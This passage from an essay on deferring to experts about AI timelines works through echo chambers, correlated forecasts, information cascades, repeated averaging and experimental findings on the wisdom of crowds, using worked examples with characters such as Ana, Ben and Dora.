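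Ana explains Ben's hunch better than he could, which raises his opinion of both her and the hunch. When he asks whom else to read, she recommends people whose work she respects, most of whom share the assumption. He judges them by the standards he picked up from her, and they do well. By now Dora looks less credible to him than when he started, though she hasn't said anything new.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose Ben starts out 60% confident in the assumption. He thinks half of all would-be guides are good judges, right on 80% of such questions, and the other half do no better than a coin toss. The table shows what happens if he updates on three guides in turn, each of whom agrees with him.

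| Guides who have agreed | Ben's confidence in the assumption | Chance he would give someone who disagrees of being a good judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 47% |
| 1 | 74% | 42% |
| 2 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 91% | 34% |

Ben's sums would be right if he had come across only these three people, and by chance. But he ignored Dora, whose disagreement should have cancelled out Ana's agreement and left him at 60%. He also found the other two through Ana, so they would probably have agreed with him whether the assumption was true or false, and by Goldman's rule their agreement should have added almost nothing to his confidence.

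Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. It can happen to anyone who uses his own beliefs to choose the experts who check those beliefs, and has no other way to discover a mistake. Nobody has to be lazy or dishonest. If Ben's assumption had been true, the same steps would have led him to good guides. So experts on a cognitive island can improve a judgement only if it is already roughly right.

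A group can't easily solve this by appointing referees either. Nguyen notes that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists. People who expect AI in 2035 and people who expect it in 2060 would probably have the same trouble agreeing on referees.

Nguyen is not very hopeful about remedies. One option is to stop filtering and let everyone influence you. Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models and got good results only when he assumed that confident people were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the process spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Another option is to stop trusting your own judgement when choosing experts, but Nguyen thinks this would sacrifice a great deal and may be impossible. He allows that a remedy between these two could exist, but he considers runaway echo chambers inevitable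 on true islands until someone finds one.

He is more optimistic about other fields, where tests and connections to neighbouring subjects give people more chances to catch a mistake. If AI timelines are only a swamp, Ben can look for steps in Ana's argument that people with no stake in the debate can check. An electricity company, for instance, could tell him whether the data centres in her forecast will have enough power.

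### Experts who believed the answer first

Even if Ben doesn't choose experts for their conclusions, the experts may have held those conclusions before they started studying the question. Emrik suggested this about philosophers of religion, and gave string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, as another example. String theorists know the most about whether it is true, but few people would become string theorists if they thought it was false.

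Surveys can be used to check his suggestion for philosophers of religion. In the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 70 of the 101 specialists accepted or leaned towards theism and 20 accepted or leaned towards atheism, which matches Emrik's figure. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that 67% of all respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards atheism, but argues against inferring from this that the case for God is weak. How much the specialists' opinion should count against that majority depends on whether they became theists by studying the arguments or were theists already.

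In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) surveyed academic philosophers of religion about influences such as upbringing and education. Seventeen of them (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes these figures and warns that they don't show philosophy turning people into atheists. Most of the respondents were theists, so more of them could lose faith than gain it.

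The percentages imply about 139 respondents. If 100 began as believers, 17% of the believers lost their faith and a third of the other 39 became believers. Non-believers changed their minds at a higher rate than believers if more than 57% of the group started out as believers.

The changes nearly cancel out, which matters more for Ben. The group had only four fewer believers after them than before. That suggests most of the theists in the field already believed before they began studying it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it relies on people's memories and leaves out anyone who lost their faith and gave up the subject.

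Studying a subject does seem to have some effect on how people judge arguments about it. First Things' *arguments for believers* (2012) reports an earlier survey in which De Cruz asked philosophers to rate the strength of arguments about God's existence. Religious belief was the main predictor of their ratings, but specialising in philosophy of religion still made a difference after she controlled for belief.

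Specialists may differ from everyone else because of what they have learned, rather than because of who chose to specialize. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. According to *2020 philpapers survey results*, 73% of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 39% of philosophers overall. It seems unlikely that many people take up decision theory because they are already committed to taking both boxes, so learning is a better explanation for this gap, though students may also just absorb their teachers' view. The post's author still thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong".

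To separate selection from learning on AI timelines, someone would need to record people's forecasts before they start studying the question and again some years later, including the forecasts of those who lose interest. Picking people at random and paying them to study it would be better still. If people who started with very different dates moved towards the same one without talking to each other, that would be good evidence that they had learned something. Ben can try a crude version by asking Ana what date she would have given before she began, and why she took up the subject. If she used to say 2070 and now says 2035, she has at least done more than defend her starting point.

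### Four grounds for deferring on AI

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, offered a different list in 2026. He sees four main reasons to defer to someone:

- They have a visibly good track record in exactly the field in question.
- They belong to a group that strongly selects people for being right about that field.
- They make correct arguments about it and very few incorrect ones.
- They are much more intelligent than you and are probably being honest.

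Time spent thinking isn't on this list either. Larsen insists on the exact field because people with good views on their own subject often have crazy views on others. This gives Ben a reason not to give too much weight to Ana being right about chips.

Larsen gives mathematicians as an example of people selected for being right. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so someone who is often wrong is unlikely to get far. Larsen is less willing to defer to philosophers, because their claims are harder to verify. In philosophy of religion, for example, the specialists may have a lot in common because of what attracted them to the subject. Larsen also qualifies his point about intelligence by noting that a few hundred years ago many of the cleverest people were superstitious.

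He then argued that superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, meet none of these conditions on AI. He considered their record on AI quite bad, and he thought tournaments select people far less strictly than mathematics does. The few superforecasters he had talked to about AI seemed smart and reasonable but didn't know much about it. He saw no more reason to defer to them for their intelligence than to defer to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

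Another commenter objected that forecasting AI's effects requires knowledge of regulation, how technologies spread and what AI can do, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. The commenter also thought Larsen's reasoning was somewhat circular, because he uses his own views about what counts as good reasoning on AI to dismiss superforecasters, who disagree with those views.

Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss those of superforecasters, but denied that this was circular. He said one proper reason to defer to people is that their arguments seem correct to you, and he didn't think the superforecasters' arguments were correct. He had dealt separately with other possible reasons to defer to them. He said the real dispute was over which past cases to compare AI with, since he thinks it is more like a new species than a normal technology.

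Larsen's answer is reasonable but incomplete. Nobody can assess an argument without using their own judgement, but Ben was using his when he ended up with three guides who shared his mistake. If Larsen is wrong to compare AI to a new species, he would probably find the superforecasters' arguments weak even if they were good. His point about their record is less open to this objection, since anyone can check whether a forecast of a test score was too low, whatever they think AI resembles.

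## What happens when deferrers defer to one another: the theory

Once Ben defers to Ana, other people may defer to him. Colleagues who know that he follows the subject ask him for a forecast, and he gives them a date close to Ana's. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have built models of groups like this. In some, everyone behaves sensibly, but the group still reaches a worse answer than its members could have reached by sharing what they knew.

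### How many forecasters are there really?

Suppose 100 people each give a date for transformative AI. The value of their average depends on how far their errors go together. Say that each person's errors have a spread of s years, that any two people have an error correlation of r, and that nobody leans early or late on average. The plain average of n such dates has a mean squared error of

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

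If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and this shrinks to s²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives m, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as that of the n correlated ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasts are worth about two.

| Forecasts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
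| 10 | 5.26 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

The value of m never exceeds 1/r, however many people join. When r is 0.5, half of each person's squared error comes from something everybody shares, and averaging can cancel only the other half. Clemen and Winkler found in a more general model that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985).

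Deference creates this kind of correlation even among people whose errors start out unrelated. Suppose 100 people like Ben, each with a spread of 12 years, each put the best weight of 0.8 on Ana, whose spread is 6. Each person's mean squared error falls from 144 to 28.8. But their dates now share most of Ana's error, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the average of all 100 is only as accurate as the average of 1.25 independent forecasters with the same individual error. The mean squared error of the group's average therefore rises from 1.44 to 23.1.

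So Ben should defer to Ana if he wants a good date for his own plans, but someone averaging all hundred dates would rather have his original one. This is the best practical case for MichaelA's advice to keep an independent impression alongside an all-things-considered view. People can act on their all-things-considered view and submit their independent impression for averaging.

### Followers who would agree anyway

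The formula for m applies to dates. For yes-or-no beliefs, Goldman's rule gives no extra weight to a follower who would echo Ana whether she was right or wrong. If her belief doubles the odds, a thousand such followers don't change them further. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". His extreme example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

Rating the followers one by one doesn't help, because each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Goldman faults a 1981 model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner on this point. Their model gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than chance, so each additional follower would move a listener further towards the guru's opinion.

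A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose the odds of a conclusion start even and three people reach it independently. If each person's belief doubles the odds, together they raise them to 8 to 1. If fifty people on the other side all echo one person, whose belief also carries a factor of 2, they only halve the odds, to 4 to 1.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent and go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman thought this a poor default, because two people in the same field may have taken their view from the same third person or group even if they never influenced each other. Goldman's objection seems right for AI timelines, where a few reports and essays reach nearly everyone who is interested.

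### When choosing a leader carries information

Coady replied to Goldman that a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow, an ability he calls meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, describes how he applies this idea to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their belief in human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they still know how to recognise a good climate scientist, and they followed these colleagues rather than the dissenters. Alexandra finds the argument persuasive.

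If Carl backs the right side in 70% of disputes like the one between Ana and Dora, his siding with Ana multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. His choice is evidence even if he has no view of his own about AI.

Lackey argued in 2013 that followers who use their judgement do add support. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses her argument using a logic exam. A student who is stuck peeks at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have the other, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's answer still counts for something if he checked Beth's working, or even if he only satisfied himself that she was reliable before copying. If he copied blindly, Lackey would discount his answer because he wasn't thinking rationally at all.

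Chad's checking helps more the more often it catches Beth's mistakes. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies her blindly, their shared answer is 83% likely to be right, the same as Beth's alone. If he catches and corrects half of her mistakes, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If he had worked the problem out separately and was as good as Beth, it would be 96%.

Alves and Posselt's Portuguese overview of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, gives an example closer to research. Two specialists separately read the same new book and accept its claim. A novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing from both than from only one, since each used their own expertise to judge the book. Two people who have read Cotra's report are in a similar position. The evidence in the report counts once, but if each of them looked for errors and would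 have found some had there been any, both searches count.

Barnett agrees with Lackey about these cases but thinks a single test explains them. Ben should ask whether he could have predicted Carl's opinion from Ana's before hearing it. If he could have predicted it with certainty, Carl's opinion adds no evidence to Ana's. The same test applies if the student already knows that Chad vetted Beth and approved of her. Chad's approval is evidence, but his copied answer adds nothing to it. If Chad had been ill on exam day and copied nothing, the student would have had just as much reason to trust Beth.

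By Barnett's test, people who defer to whoever has thought most about a question add little or no evidence when they agree with that person. Suppose Ben knows that Ana has spent longer on timelines than anyone else, and that his colleagues follow whoever has spent longest. He could have predicted all their dates from hers, so their agreement gives him no further evidence. Appealing to their meta-expertise doesn't change this, because choosing Ana took no skill that he lacks. He does get some evidence from followers who chose her after reading several forecasters and might have chosen Dora.

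Opinions can fail the test even if nobody copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn judges by head movements, which is also right 90% of the time. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, the chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions' answers are in effect one piece of evidence. Similarly, a hundred people who separately put the same figures into Cotra's framework would get the same dates and would count as one forecaster.

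Some followers are hard to recognise because their opinions aren't fully predictable. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers are right more often than not, and they can't be predicted with certainty from hers. But anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six, and nothing about the exam. Someone who has seen only Chad's answer would still learn from Beth's. A person whose timeline is a half-remembered version of Ana's is this kind of follower.

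A follower can also be more accurate than everyone he follows. If three friends are each right 80% of the time and work independently, someone who adopts their majority answer will be right 89.6% of the time. If Ben can ask only one person, the follower is the best one to ask. But if Ben has already heard from the three friends, he shouldn't count the follower's answer as a fourth opinion. The same goes for someone who reports the average of the well-known AI forecasts.

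Coady extends his argument to rumours. People are less likely to repeat a story they find implausible, so he thinks a rumour normally becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra is not convinced, because a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible if they fit those beliefs. He notes, though, that research has found that workplace rumours are fairly accurate and become more so over time. He suggests this is because the truth matters to the people repeating them, several people have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. A date for transformative AI that circulates among researchers meets some of these conditions. The researchers care whether the date is right and mostly know one another, but none of them has observed the outcome.

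### Information cascades

So far Ben has been looking at a group from outside. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, modelled how such groups form when people decide one after another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, which is the right choice if they care only about their own accuracy.

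In the simplest model, people take turns predicting, yes or no, whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Both answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, so nobody starts out better informed. People hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

Ana goes first and says whatever her evidence suggests. Suppose she says yes. If Ben's evidence also points to yes, he agrees. If it points to no, it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin.

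Carl has now heard two yeses. He knows that Ana's evidence pointed to yes and that Ben's probably did too, which together outweigh one piece of evidence on the other side. So he says yes even if his own evidence points to no. Dora can tell that Carl would have said yes whatever his own evidence was, so she learns nothing from his answer. That leaves her in the same position he was in, and she says yes too, as does everyone after her.

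If Ana and Ben had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Carl would have started afresh, as though he were first. The chances for each pair, if the true answer is yes, are:

| What the pair says | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes (a correct cascade begins) | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) | 48% |
| Both no (a wrong cascade begins) | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) | 28% |
| One of each (the next person starts afresh) | remainder | 24% |

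A cascade begins after two answers 76% of the time, and after ten answers it has failed to begin less than once in a thousand tries. The share of cascades that settle on the right answer is 48/76, or 63.2%. The other 36.8% settle on the wrong one. For evidence of any accuracy p above one half, the survey gives the share of correct cascades as

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Someone who used only his own evidence would be wrong 40% of the time. Listening to a long line of people lowers that by only about three percentage points, because almost all of their evidence stays private. If the first hundred people had shown one another their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

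A group can do worse when a better-informed person goes first. Suppose Ana's evidence is 61% accurate and everyone else's is 60%, and that they all know this. Because Ana's evidence is slightly better, Ben copies her when they differ instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him copies her too, so the whole group is right 61% of the time instead of 63.2%. The group would gain from following Ana only if her evidence were more than 63.2% accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ana fashion leaders. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts keep a similar order. A group discussing timelines could do the same by asking its best-known forecaster to speak last.

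Mild overconfidence can help, for the opposite reason. If Ben slightly overrates his own evidence, he will follow it when it conflicts with Ana's instead of tossing a coin. Everyone who knows this can then infer his evidence from his choice. This raises the group's eventual accuracy from 63% to 66%, and it would reach 69% if everyone who faced a tie did the same. This gives some support to people who insist on forming their own view of AI timelines, though more because doing so helps the group than because it makes them more likely to be right.

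Cascades are also easier to break than their size suggests. If Carl hears two yeses and holds evidence for no, he says yes with only 53% confidence. The thousandth person, if he also holds evidence for no, is no more confident than Carl, because the answers given after Ben's reveal nothing about the evidence behind them. One new piece of public evidence against the cascade, no better than what each person already has, is therefore enough to make the next person rely on his own evidence again. A field that reached its shared opinion this way might abandon it suddenly, and an outsider could easily assume that a lot had been discovered.

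All this depends on people giving coarse answers. If they stated probabilities, Ana would say 60%, and Ben would then say 69% or 50% depending on his evidence. Carl could tell which way Ben's evidence pointed, everyone after him could do the same, and no cascade would form. A forecast given as a probability distribution is therefore much safer to pass along a line of people than a remark that AI is coming soon.

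But adding a few more options isn't always an improvement. Suppose each person's evidence is 70% accurate, and people may answer 0%, 50% or 100%, choosing whichever is closest to what they believe. Ana believes either 70% or 30%, depending on her evidence, and answers 50% in both cases because it is the closest option. Ben learns nothing from her answer, so he also says 50%, as does everyone after him. If they could answer only yes or no, the same people would have revealed some of their evidence. People who answer every question about AI timelines with "it could go either way" may be hiding evidence from one another in the same way.

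People who give exact numbers can still copy one another into error. In Banerjee's model, people choose any point on a line and get a reward only if they hit the right one exactly. Some of them have a tip, which is either perfectly correct or worthless, and they can't tell which. Because a near miss earns nothing, people copy an earlier choice exactly or pick a different point rather than use their tip to adjust it slightly, and the group can settle on a wrong point. In forecasting, a date that is off by one year is nearly as good as the right one, but people who simply repeat someone's median year behave as if a near miss earned nothing.

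The cascade models assume that people draw exactly these inferences, an assumption that economists have tested in laboratories.

### Loops

In a cascade, information flows only from earlier people to later ones, but colleagues who talk every week also hear back from people they have influenced.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with even odds on transformative AI by 2040. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is yes as if it is no, which moves each of them to odds of 2 to 1. When they compare notes, they should multiply their odds, because the two pieces of evidence are independent. Both should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, and stop there.

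Suppose they meet again the following week. Ben says his odds are 4 to 1, and Ana treats this as new evidence. She multiplies her own 4 to 1 by his and gets 16 to 1. Ben does the same with hers.

| Conversations so far | Odds each gives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

After three conversations they are almost certain, even though they still have only the two pieces of evidence that justified 80% confidence. If that evidence were misleading, they would be just as sure of something false.

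Disagreement at the start doesn't always prevent this. If Ana has evidence worth 4 to 1 in favour and Ben has evidence worth 2 to 1 against, their first conversation correctly brings both of them to 2 to 1 in favour. They then agree, so the odds go to 4 to 1, 16 to 1 and 256 to 1 as before. The odds stop changing after the first conversation only if their evidence cancels exactly.

Barnett's test shows where they went wrong. After the first conversation, Ana could have predicted that Ben would be at 4 to 1, so hearing it again told her nothing. If he came back with 12 to 1, she would know that he had found new evidence worth 3 to 1, and she should multiply her own 4 to 1 by 3, which also brings her to 12 to 1. She can do this only if she remembers what Ben already knew and how much of it came from her.

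Keeping track of an opinion is much harder when it comes back through other people. Suppose only Ana has any evidence, worth 2 to 1. Ben adopts her odds, Carl adopts Ben's, and Ana later hears 2 to 1 from Carl without knowing where he got it. She multiplies her odds by his, as if his were new evidence, and gets 4 to 1. If the new figure passes through Ben and Carl and back to her, she goes to 16 to 1. Three people now seem to support a confident forecast based on one modest piece of evidence. Few people multiply odds so mechanically, but someone who feels a little surer each time he hears a colleague agree is making a milder version of the same mistake.

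### Averaging over and over

People who average their opinions don't become more certain in this way, because an average never lies outside the range of the opinions that went into it. But repeated averaging still affects whose opinion prevails. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, using the same weights each time.

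Suppose Ana's initial forecast is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Carl's is 2050. Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on her own forecast and 0.2 on Ben's. Ben puts 0.5 on Ana's and 0.5 on Carl's. Carl puts 0.5 on Ana's and 0.5 on Ben's.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 1 | 2032 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 2 | 2033.6 | 2033.5 | 2036 |
| 3 | 2033.6 | 2034.8 | 2033.6 |
| 4 | 2033.8 | 2033.6 | 2034.2 |

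They converge on a date just before 2034, though the plain average of their starting dates is 2040. The final date is itself a weighted average of the starting dates, and the weights show each person's influence. To find them, note that a person's influence comes from whoever listens to them, in proportion to how much the listener listens and how influential the listener is. Writing a, b and c for the three shares gives

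a = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.5c
b = 0.2a + 0.5c
c = 0.5b

Since the shares add up to 1, Ana has 71% of the influence, Ben 19% and Carl 10%.

Part of Ana's influence comes from how little she listens. If she put 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on Ben, her share would drop to 50% and the group would settle near 2037. If she listened to nobody, everyone would end up at exactly 2030. This would happen even if the others gave her a weight of only 1% each, though it would take longer.

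Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how good Ana is. If all three have independent errors with a spread of 12 years, the plain average has a mean squared error of 48, compared with 80 for the date they converge on. In the terms used earlier, the three are worth 1.8 forecasters. But if Ana's spread is 6 years and the others' is 12, the ideal weights are 67%, 17% and 17%, close to those the group arrived at by accident. The mean squared error of the group's date is then 24.9, barely above the best possible 24 and well below the plain average's 36. The same habits of listening can therefore help a group on some questions and hurt it on others, depending on whether its most stubborn member is an expert.

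DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, trace the problem to people's failure to allow for repetition, which they call persuasion bias. In the first round, Ben learns something from Ana's forecast of 2030. In the second, Ana's date has moved slightly towards Ben's, and Carl's already reflects much of Ana's, but Ben averages them as if both were new information. As a result, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. DeMarzo and colleagues also found that opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics. The same people listen to one another on every issue, so the disagreements that take longest to fade divide the same people each time. If this happened among AI researchers, someone's timeline would predict their views on other questions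 about AI, even if no argument connected the two.

A large group of naive averagers can still estimate a quantity very accurately. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider people who start with independent, noisy estimates. They prove that everyone's opinion converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

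If everyone starts with the same spread s, the mean squared error of the final date is s² times the sum of everybody's squared share of the influence. That sum is at least the square of the largest share, so if one person keeps 30% of the influence, the error can't fall below 0.09s² however many people join. The sum also can't exceed the largest share, so the error is tiny when that share is tiny.

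Golub and Jackson name prominent groups as one obstacle. Suppose ten people share all the influence equally and ten thousand others listen to them. The final date reflects only ten independent forecasts, and adding a million more listeners would not change that. Clarke suspects that most timelines go back to about ten people. If that is true, those people are a group like this. The survey evidence on who defers to whom bears directly on this suspicion.

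Quick agreement is no sign that a group is right. In a shorter version of *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Jackson and Golub (2020) note that whether people reach the truth is unrelated to how fast they approach a consensus.

DeGroot's model assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, which is unrealistic for AI timelines. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets most people start with none. They adopt the first opinion that reaches them, and an informed person's long-run weight depends on how many people were closest to them in the network and how many contacts those people have. Suppose an office has 100 people with equally many contacts, and only Ana, Ben and Carl have studied timelines. Ana talks to most newcomers, so 80 people including her start from her date, 15 from Ben's and 5 from Carl's. Repeated averaging then gives Ana 80% of the influence,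 and the three studies together are only as informative as 1.5 equally weighted ones. According to the paper, a network that would pool everyone's information if everyone started with some may use only a fraction of it when most people start with none.

### When a chain does no harm

None of these results shows that a deference chain is bad in itself. If Ben copies Ana, Carl copies Ben and Dora copies Carl, then Dora's date is exactly as accurate as Ana's. If Ana's spread is 6 years and the others would have managed 12 on their own, copying halves their spread, and it would do the same in a chain of fifty people provided nobody garbled the date. But people usually introduce errors when they pass a date on. If each person adds an independent error with a spread of 2 years, the mean squared error grows by 4 at every step, from 36 for Ana's date to 144 after 27 steps, the same as guessing for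 oneself.

The harm comes when people don't know they are looking at a chain. A newcomer might hear 2035 from Ana and ten colleagues who copied her. If he takes them for eleven independent forecasters, each with a spread of 6 years, he will think their average has a spread of 1.8 years. His date is still the best available, but his 80% interval will run about 2 years either side of it when it should run nearly 8.

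Once someone disagrees with Ana, the newcomer's date gets worse as well. Suppose Ana says 2035, and Dora, who works separately and is just as accurate, says 2060. The newcomer should settle around the middle of 2047, halfway between them. If he averages all twelve people he has heard, he gets 2037. Ana's ten followers, who know nothing that she doesn't, have moved his estimate about ten years toward hers.

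He could avoid this if each of the ten said that the date was Ana's. He would then count her once and Dora once, however many people had repeated them. Ana would also recognise her own date when it came back to her, so no loop could start. A deference chain therefore does no harm if the source is good, everyone along the chain knows who the source is, and nobody counts her twice. People can meet the last two conditions by naming whom they got a date from, as Clarke asked. They still have to find out some other way whether Ana is a good source.

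## Experiments on following experts and following other people

In theory, Ben should usually average the forecasts he can find, unless one forecaster is much better than the others and easy to identify. In experiments, people often look for the best forecaster instead, partly because they don't expect averaging to work.

### What people expect from an average

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll report four experiments on how accurate people expect averaging to be. Many participants thought the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than a typical one of those estimates. That is true only without bracketing, when both estimates fall on the same side of the truth. Fewer people made the mistake when bracketing was common or when the experimenters made it easier to see.

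*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early version of a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, reports the same belief among 96 adults. They read about a five-person committee that forecast attendance at a film series. The best forecaster was off by 10 people on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 adults said 30. That is the worst possible result, and it happens only if all five forecasters always err in the same direction.

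Someone who thinks averaging gives mediocre results will prefer to pick one estimate. Soll and Larrick, who proposed the PAR model, studied how often people do this when they have their own estimate and an advisor's. In a representative study from 2009, participants kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, switched to the advisor's 10.0% of the time, and moved roughly halfway only 17.5% of the time. Studies of advice often report that people move about 30% of the way towards an advisor on average. Someone who keeps his own date seven times out of ten and copies Ana's the other three would produce the same average, so the 30% figure alone is not evidence that people weight advice cautiously.

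People choose whichever estimate they think is better, and they often wrongly think it is their own. *They don't Know Better than I do* used a task in which the crowd was always more accurate than the individual, and found that people still preferred to see for themselves.

These participants had already formed an opinion, but many people asked about AI timelines have none to overrate. Mannes and colleagues report that people without an opinion of their own tend to weight advisors by how expert they seem. If one advisor seems to know more than the rest, they often use only that person's estimate. This is close to deferring to whoever has thought most about the question, and it suggests that the usual finding that people listen too little may not hold for timelines.

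### One expert or several

In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of its panel of about 50 economists over the previous six months. A reader who then copied his forecasts for the next six months would have ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

To find out whether Sohn's case was typical, Mannes and colleagues compared three strategies: using the judge with the best record, averaging all the judges, and averaging a select crowd of those with the best records. One dataset contained 31,700 estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, which professional economists made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each strategy's error as a share of the typical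 judge's error. The figures for select crowds are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Select crowd, chosen on last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

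Copying the best judge did better than copying a typical one, but worse than averaging everyone. Select crowds clearly beat the best judge in both sets of data, but their advantage over the whole crowd was smaller and not always statistically significant. The 2014 article added simulations and extended the analysis to 90 archival data sets. It recommended averaging about five knowledgeable judges, which worked well across a wide range of conditions.

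The group doesn't have to be exactly five people. In Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll explains that in one survey of economists, the ten with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and accuracy fell as more were added. A few people are enough because the first few improve accuracy the most. When Soll asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a bottle, one student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from ten to fifty.

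Other researchers have found similar results with other ways of choosing judges. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* used 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. Its method gives weight to people who make the group's forecast more accurate, and it beat methods based on each person's own accuracy. It can favour someone like Dora, whose errors differ from everyone else's. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* analysed fantasy football teams and also found that small crowds chosen in advance could beat large ones. But many players would have scored more points by imitating someone who had done well before, which supports plain copying too.

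Track records can mislead people who choose for themselves which forecast to follow. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to predict American interest rates over 24 rounds by relying on a panel of 11 economists. After each round, the students saw how accurate every economist had been. In the first round, before seeing any results, 66 of the 80 chose the panel's average. In later rounds, typically only 17 did.

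Half the students could choose only one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. Their error was 0.55 percentage points when they chose one economist and 0.44 when they chose the average. The other half could also average any group they liked. They chose a single economist only 13% of the time, but they usually averaged too few, most often just two. Always averaging all 11 would have given an error of 0.48, which only 16 of the 80 students beat. The best select crowd, made up of the six most accurate economists from the previous round, would have given an error of 0.46, only slightly better.

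All these select crowds depended on members' records on similar questions that were soon answered. For transformative AI, Ben would have to rely on other signs of expertise, and Mannes and colleagues list several that mislead people, including confidence, talkativeness and how much information someone has. The last is worrying for anyone who defers to whoever has thought most. But Mannes and colleagues also suggest that people can often tell who the better members of a group are, even when they can't pick out the best.

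That is a reason for Ben to choose five forecasters instead of one. Even if his method of choosing is worthless, he still gets the average of five people. But the benefit shrinks if the method picks people who think alike. By the formula for m in the previous section, five forecasters are worth 1.7 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. The five people who have thought longest about timelines have probably read one another's work, so Ben might do better to replace one or two of them with capable people from other fields.

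### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, tested whether people follow one another into information cascades, as economic models predict. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and students took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for being right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and in some of these the students settled on the wrong urn.

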